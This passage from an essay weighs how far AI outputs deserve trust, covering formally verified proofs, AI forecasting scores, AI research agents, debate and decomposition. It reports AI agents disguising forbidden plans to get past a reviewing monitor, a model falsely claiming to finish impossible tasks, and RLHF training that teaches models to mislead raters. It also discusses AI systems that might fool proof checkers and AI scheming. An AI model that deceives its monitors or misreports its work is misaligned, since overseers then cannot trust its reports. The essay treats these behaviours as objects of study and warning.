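When Michael Atiyah claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2018, listeners had to weigh his medals against his age and recent mistakes. Alpöge's listeners could have asked similar questions. He works for the company that makes Claude, and he announced the proof a day after the company's stock market debut, a coincidence he called "horrible". But nobody has to decide how much this conflict of interest should count against him, because the kernels would have accepted the same file from anyone. A valid certificate makes the author's reputation almost irrelevant to whether the proof is correct, even for a reader who cannot follow the argument.

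The earlier example of the famous conjecture shows how large the effect is. Students announced one correct proof and about 5,000 flawed ones, so their announcements were right about 0.02% of the time, compared with 66% for specialists. Suppose everyone had to submit a Lean proof of a statement already in Mathlib, all the correct provers could do so, and one flawed proof in a million got through. The students' 5,000 flawed proofs would then produce 0.005 false certificates on average. A student's certificate would be right about 99.5% of the time and a specialist's more than 99.9999% of the time, so a listener could treat them alike for almost any purpose.

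This depends on flawed proofs almost never passing. If one flawed submission in a thousand deliberately exploited a bug, five of the students' 5,000 would pass, and a student's certificate would be right only about 17% of the time. The specialist's would still be right more than 99.9% of the time, because so few of her announcements are wrong. If people or AI systems learn to fool the kernels, the author's honesty and ability will matter again.

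Hours after Alpöge posted his note, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 900 pages long. Its author, Alessandro Masullo, is an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Masullo says it is not fit for submission. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers it credible and free of major gaps.

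Everything from the earlier sections still applies to Masullo's draft. An outsider has to ask how often Conrad approves flawed proofs, how thoroughly he read this one, and whether he might be too generous to a former student. Nobody needs to ask these things about Alpöge's code, but Masullo presumably understands his own argument and can explain it to anyone who gets stuck.

### Correct but not yet understood

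Alpöge cannot fully explain his proof. Mint quotes him as saying that he is presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". His work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Daniel Litt, who had complained about the AI-generated garbage in the First Proof round, considers the proof extremely likely to be correct but says that no human understands it yet.

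Mathematicians want proofs partly for the methods in them, not only to establish that a theorem is true. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thinks a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics. A certificate that the proof is correct can't provide that. It does immediately settle the many results that mathematicians had proved on the assumption that the hypothesis is true, because those results depend only on its truth.

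Formalising a theorem that people have already proved can teach them even less. Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code. He compiled the code himself, but he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

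David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, argues in CNA that mathematicians should now give more credit for "digesting" proofs, a term he takes from Terence Tao. Digesting a proof means simplifying it, explaining it and connecting it with what people already know. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already drafted an explanation of the methods in Alpöge's proof. Lean can't check whether an explanation picks out the right ideas, so a reader who relies on Rubinstein's account is still relying on his expertise.

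A certificate is also not enough for the Clay Institute, whose rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 22 November its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. The rules date from a time when acceptance was the best available evidence that a proof was correct. For this proof, the two-year wait will probably show more about whether people can understand it than about whether it is correct.

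### When the proof is secret

Between 26 October and 10 November, outsiders had no way to check OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory. They knew that OpenAI's earlier mathematics had mostly held up, that the company stood to gain from the publicity, and that five eminent physicists had agreed to look at the proof. Their willingness to look was weak evidence, because they would probably have agreed to examine such an important claim whether or not it was right. The committee said it wanted to be convinced of the proof before releasing it.

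Secrecy is some evidence against a claim. Suppose a company publishes a sound certificate at once 80% of the time and a defective one 40% of the time. A defective certificate is then three times as likely to be held back, so a listener who was 90% sure of the result should drop to 75% when the company doesn't publish at once. OpenAI seems to have had no technical reason to wait. According to its announcement, quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, it finished the Lean proof of Yang–Mills existence on 16 October, ten days before it told the public. On the day of the announcement, it released its model's output for two other results. Even the group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on publication called for the details at once.

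The committee's verdict on 10 November was much better evidence, since five experts would be unlikely to endorse a formal statement they thought was wrong. But it was still testimony, whereas the Lean code let outsiders check the theorem without relying on the committee. The committee said it did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof. Woit writes that within hours other groups were using AI agents to turn the code into readable accounts.

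OpenAI had also claimed more in its announcement than the Lean code covered. It said it had proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and of a "unified completion of the Standard Model", physicists' theory of the known particles. No code or text for these claims was public until the committee released the remaining material.

Woit then read it and objected, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, that the supposed completion has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives many particles their mass. He called OpenAI's description fraudulent. The committee defended the delay by saying it had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. But OpenAI had already distributed the claim, and for a month only people with access to the proof could have raised Woit's objection.

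## AI judgements that nothing can check soon

OpenAI withheld its Yang–Mills proof for about a month, and then outsiders could read the argument. Some AI judgements will stay uncheckable for much longer. An AI system might give a 70% chance that a certain country will have nuclear weapons in 2060, or read a new paper and say its conclusions are sound. Nobody can settle the forecast before 2060, and many papers' conclusions are never decisively tested. The listener still needs to know how often the system makes such claims when they are false, but she has few settled cases to count.

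### Where expertise can exist

Perhaps nobody, human or machine, can be good at such judgements. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting the mistakes of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses whose intuitions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for reliable intuitive judgement. The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person can see predict what will happen, and the person needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback, but the cues available to them predict very little. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

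Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition well. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance, and simple statistical rules beat them. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

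An American intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, and its results were more encouraging. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), systematic tracking of accuracy identified people and methods that did substantially better than the baselines. The best of these people became known as superforecasters. Most questions concerned the next few months, so the forecasters got the answers soon enough to learn from them.

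In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi draws a more sweeping conclusion from this kind of research. He argues that an expert's word is evidence only if expert judgements are reliable, and that under uncertainty they often aren't. He cites studies in which experts did no better than novices or chance, and others in which they had the same biases as novices. Estate agents and undergraduates, for example, both start from an initial figure and adjust it too little. Mizrahi reports that Douglas Walton accused him of ignoring the other premises that a good appeal to an expert needs, and that another critic called him a radical sceptic about expertise. He replies that all arguments from expert opinion assume that an expert's judgement is evidence, however many premises they have.

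Mizrahi asks whether anyone would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time. Few people would, but an expert who answers yes-or-no questions with that accuracy still provides weak evidence, because her answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. Experts can also share novices' biases and still make fewer mistakes. Mathematicians may be as overconfident as anyone, but those in Inglis and Alcock's experiment were far better than undergraduates at rejecting flawed proofs. Mizrahi's scepticism is much more convincing where Kahneman and Klein's conditions fail, as they do for most of the judgements in this section.

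The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a further difficulty in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018). Someone who knows nothing about engines can tell a good mechanic from a bad one by whether the car starts. Nguyen thinks outsiders have no such test in some fields, such as ethics and art appreciation, where it takes good judgement to recognise good judgement in others. He calls these fields cognitive islands. A person with poor judgement will choose poor advisers, learn from them, and then choose even worse ones. Goldman's five kinds of evidence help her less here, because she can't assess a track record if she can't tell which past judgements were right.

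People alive in 2060 can see whether a forecast for that year came true, so the forecast is not on an island in Nguyen's sense, but that test comes too late for anyone deciding now whether to believe it. A verdict on a piece of research is closer to Nguyen's problem, because outsiders mostly have to ask other researchers whether the reviewer was right. AI systems can get feedback far faster than people can, since their developers can set thousands of questions in a day and mark them at once, but this works only for questions whose answers the developers have.

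### How AI systems score as forecasters

There is now a good deal of evidence on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit group, runs a test called ForecastBench, in which people and AI systems give probabilities for events that have not happened yet. The answers therefore cannot be in any model's training data, as Epoch AI points out. A program generates some of the questions from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting websites.

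The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would match the model by being about 89% sure of every answer and the superforecasters by being about 91% sure, so the gap was already small.

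The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Market questions often concern one-off events, so they probably test judgement better than questions a program can answer from a long series of past figures.

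The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024, and it estimates how they would do on newer questions by a statistical extrapolation that it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed record of human performance. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the result.

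A more awkward problem is that entrants can see the market's price. Good Judgment suspects, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that some simply submit it. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public scores, Dominus (2026) found that 442 forecasters had done worse on market questions than the price they were given. After a correction for the number of forecasters tested, none had reliably done better. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. If that analysis is right, the best entrants match the crowd but add little to it. Like the student who repeats a theorem from that morning's lecture, an AI system that repeats the market's price may be reliable, but only because its source is.

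Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares its professional forecasters with AI bots on new questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance. The professionals had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so it matters a lot which bot a listener consults.

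In September 2026, an AI system won one of Metaculus's seasonal public tournaments for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems took second and fifth place. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but his change of mind fits the scores. On questions that resolve within a few months, a listener has about as much reason to believe the best AI systems as the best people.

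### From next month to 2060

Suppose an AI forecaster is one of two kinds, both of which answer 90% of yes-or-no questions about next month correctly. The first kind understands what causes events and gets 75% of questions about 2060 right. The second follows prices and trends and gets only 50% of them right. If a listener starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, testing the forecaster on a thousand questions about next month will confirm the 90% figure very accurately. But she will be no closer to knowing which kind she has, because both would produce the same record. She should therefore expect its answers about 2060 to be right 62.5% of the time, which gives them a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, compared with 9 for its answers about next month.

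More short-term questions won't help her tell the two kinds apart. She needs questions on which they would score differently, and the evidence so far suggests that good scores don't always carry over even to similar questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test of conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Much long-range advice is also conditional, because people usually ask about the distant future to decide what to do now.

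The inference also requires the patterns behind the short-range record to continue. In an experiment that began in 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, asked AI experts and superforecasters to predict how well AI systems would do on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both groups badly underestimated progress. By the second year the AI researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters, who had excellent records on other subjects, were still underestimating progress. One plausible explanation is that they relied on past rates of change, which usually works, in a field where the rate was rising.

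The forecaster's sources of information have to stay similar too. An AI system that does well by combining this week's news with a market price has neither for most events in 2060. However, people who forecast better at short range also seem to forecast better at somewhat longer range. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. This is good evidence, but 300 days is less than 3% of the way to 2060.

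*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can be calibrated directly on a single distant event such as the arrival of AI with general human-level abilities. These tournaments would help most if the milestones were steps towards that event. A system that has correctly forecast each step towards a technology has shown more understanding of it than one with a good record on elections. But distant forecasts tend to succeed or fail together. If a system is wrong about how fast AI will develop, it will probably also be wrong about employment, energy use and military power in 2060. A hundred such forecasts might therefore provide only a handful of independent tests.

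### Two studies of AI research

First Proof tested AI systems on mathematics that people had worked out but not yet published. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, did the same for AI research with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data no longer resembles the data it was trained on. The researchers gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of access to the model and additional computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

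The agents did all the engineering the research required. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although the human team had to fix one bug in the software that ran them. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. In one case, an agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and inferred from too little evidence that no such signal could work.

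Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. They therefore failed mostly through lack of competence, in ways a listener would not have predicted from the quality of the code.

The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, which gives some evidence about AI verdicts. One free reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this verdict in their final reports. The agents' own reviewer, which saw only the finished document, did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. It noticed many of the same faults as the human authors, but gave them no more weight than minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether this reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected anything. If it would have rejected anything, its rejections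 have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence that a paper is bad.

People's verdicts on research aren't very reliable either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If the conference accepts a quarter of submissions, one committee's approval raises the chance that another would approve from 25% to 50%, which only triples the odds. The researchers who graded the agents' work knew their questions far better than a typical reviewer, but they also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models might do better, although a run with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

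A second study gave much better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running the same Claude model look for ways to correct ten kinds of alignment failure in smaller models. These are behaviours that developers did not intend, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, five agents had up to 48 hours to propose training methods, try them for about 30 minutes at a time, and see how the trained model scored on three to five existing tests. A method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

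The best method for each failure improved the model's score on all ten final tests, which the agents had never seen. If the methods had no effect, each score would still improve about half the time by luck, but all ten would improve in only about one study in a thousand. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly reduced the bad behaviour in longer conversations with an automated auditor.

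The hidden tests matter because the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. If 150 useless methods each received a score with a random error of about 5 points, the best would appear to be an improvement of about 13 points. Its expected improvement on a new test would be zero. Chen and colleagues also found that the best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, but this comparison is less informative. The people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, and the winning AI score was still the best of many noisy ones.

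Both sets of agents used the same model, so the difference in how far to believe them comes mainly from what they claimed. A separate program can check in minutes whether a method raises the score on a test the agent has not seen. But only someone who understands the research question can judge whether the experiments were the right ones to answer it. Some of the authors work at Anthropic, which makes the agents' model, but a hidden test limits how much that interest could have affected the score.

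A reader who concludes from the score that "this model is now safe" is again making a judgement that nothing can check soon. Chen and colleagues say that the tests are only proxies for how models behave in use. They measured ten known failures, and their method has no score to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a test.

### When training rewards approval

As far as anyone could tell, the agents in the Kirgis study made honest mistakes. Sincerity is a separate worry, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers that people approve of. This is nearly the same as rewarding true answers when people can recognise the truth, but otherwise it may teach the model to produce errors that people will miss.

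Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that training a model on reviewers' approval concentrates its remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even while the model improves, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and reviewers approve 90% of the correct ones, catch 90% of obvious flaws and catch 10% of subtle ones. Training then removes all the obvious flaws. In half of those cases the model learns the right answer, and in the other half it learns to give a wrong answer whose flaw is subtle.

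| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 760 |
| Wrong answers with an obvious flaw | 320 | 0 |
| Wrong answers with a subtle flaw | 80 | 240 |
| Share of wrong answers that reviewers approve | 26% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of approval | about 3.5 | 1 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 84% | 76% |

The model is right more often after training, but a reviewer's approval is no longer evidence of whether a particular answer is right. Someone who relies only on approved answers is worse off than before, even though the reviewers would see a large rise in quality.

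Wen and colleagues found a milder version of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings. They gave people a few minutes per answer to judge a model's work on reading comprehension and programming. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. If reviewers approved, say, 80% of right answers both before and after, and their approval of wrong ones rose from 40% to 64%, the likelihood ratio of approval would fall from 2 to 1.25.

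More recent models still make false claims of success. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished impossible programming tasks in 29% of samples. Every such claim was false, so the 29% is a direct measurement of how often the model falsely claims success on tasks of that kind. The finding doesn't establish that training on approval caused the false claims.

The alignment study contains a closer parallel. Chen and colleagues had another AI system review the agents' plans, and in eight of 1,601 cases (0.5%) an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. One agent reasoned that it could defend its copied test material as "a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of these attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard. But finding them required a second monitor to read the agents' reasoning,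 and the count excludes any attempts that monitor missed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Why fluency stops being a sign of truth

A listener who can't check a claim often judges it by the explanation that comes with it. When the speaker is a person, this is reasonable up to a point, because it is hard to discuss a technical subject fluently and in detail without knowing something about it. Suppose that 60% of people who know a subject can give a detailed, well-organised answer to a question about it, compared with 6% of those who don't. A good explanation then multiplies the odds that the speaker knows the subject by 10. If an AI system gives an equally polished explanation 99% of the time when its answer is right and 97% of the time when it is wrong, the explanation multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only about 1.02.

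The explanation can still change the listener's beliefs, even when it provides little evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 written conversations. In the first of their four studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes.

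The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI systems to replies of human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The restriction cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

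People also barely noticed when the claims were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

These conversations were about policy, where people can reasonably disagree whatever the facts, so the results do not directly measure how easily an AI system can make someone believe a false forecast or a bad paper. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI systems had also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. Some of the systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. But the study gives good reason to doubt that listeners can protect themselves by noticing which explanations sound right.

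Developers may find this hard to correct because, as Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) points out, it is easier to measure whether an AI system has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded her of something true. With a forecast about 2060, a developer can collect ratings today of how convincing the reasoning is, but has to wait 34 years to learn how accurate the forecast was.

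### Debate between AI systems

One proposed remedy uses a second AI system to find flaws that a human judge would miss. The two systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides which answer is right. If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, a judge who checks five at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If the opposing system can identify the false step, rewarding it for winning gives it an incentive to point that step out, and the judge then has to check only that one. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that training both systems to win will also make them honest.

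The best-known positive result comes from the 2024 paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Khan and colleagues had two models read a story and argue over a question about it in front of judges who had not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, the opposite of what one might fear from Hackenburg's results. A likely reason is that each model faced an opponent that could write just as much just as quickly.

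The debaters in that experiment could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. The judge of a debate about a distant forecast, such as one for 2060, would have no text to settle any of the steps and would have to weigh two plausible accounts of how the world works. Bowkis and colleagues make a related objection about research. Debate is designed for arguments in which the conclusion follows if every step is right, but judging whether an AI system is safe requires weighing many uncertain findings that may all depend on the same assumptions. If the two debaters come from the same model, they may also miss the same flaw.

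### Breaking a question into parts

A judge could instead divide a hard question into smaller ones that she can check. Forethought suggests that people who can spot-check parts of an AI system's argument could be more sceptical of unsupported claims and still believe the supported ones. It is somewhat encouraging that Cassi's forecasting system, the strongest on ForecastBench in July 2026, generates sub-questions, searches for current information on each, and combines the forecasts of several models. But its developers divide the question to get a better answer, and its score doesn't show whether a person could check the parts or how much the division contributed.

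The main difficulty is putting the parts back together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that a new AI system is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own goals. If the papers share a false assumption, they could all find evidence against scheming even if the system were scheming, and adding more papers of the same kind would barely help. A reviewer who checked every paper and found no mistakes could still be far too confident that the system isn't scheming.

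Some parts of the divided question also still require judgement. It is easy to check whether an experiment ran correctly, but judging how much an experiment on a small model tells us about a large one is hard in the same way as the original question. Dividing the question helps only if people judge the parts better than they would have judged the whole. Bowkis and colleagues regard this as unproven for the research they discuss.

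### Questions with hidden answers

Neither debate nor decomposition measures how often the AI system is wrong. To measure this, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the system doesn't. Kirgis and colleagues' study is the best recent example of this approach for open-ended research, and it found weaknesses that coding tests would have missed. Researchers could test verdicts in the same way with fewer resources. They could collect unpublished papers, some sound and some with serious flaws that their authors had already found, and ask an AI system which were which. The results would give both frequencies in the likelihood ratio.

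Such a test needs more than two papers. Even if the system approved none of 29 flawed papers, its true rate of false approval could still be as high as 10%. The larger objection is that the test can only use papers whose flaws people have found. An AI reviewer might do well on those and still miss the errors that human reviewers miss, especially if it learned from their reviews.

Researchers can test an AI forecaster on past events, whose outcomes are already known. Companies can already give an AI forecaster a snapshot of old data, wipe its memory and run it again, which is impossible with a human forecaster. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that this kind of test is error-prone, because information from after the forecast date often leaks in. For example, the model may have already read who won the election it is asked to forecast. Forethought suggests a cleaner test, in which developers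 train a capable model only on old text. If such a model had read nothing written after 1990, researchers could ask it about 2024 and check its 34-year forecasts immediately.

That would be much better evidence about 2060 than a good record on next month's questions, if developers could find enough old text to train a capable model. But all the questions would come from a single period of history, so a model that happened to be right about the internet and the rise of China might do well on hundreds of them. A listener would still have to decide how much the next 34 years will resemble the last 34.
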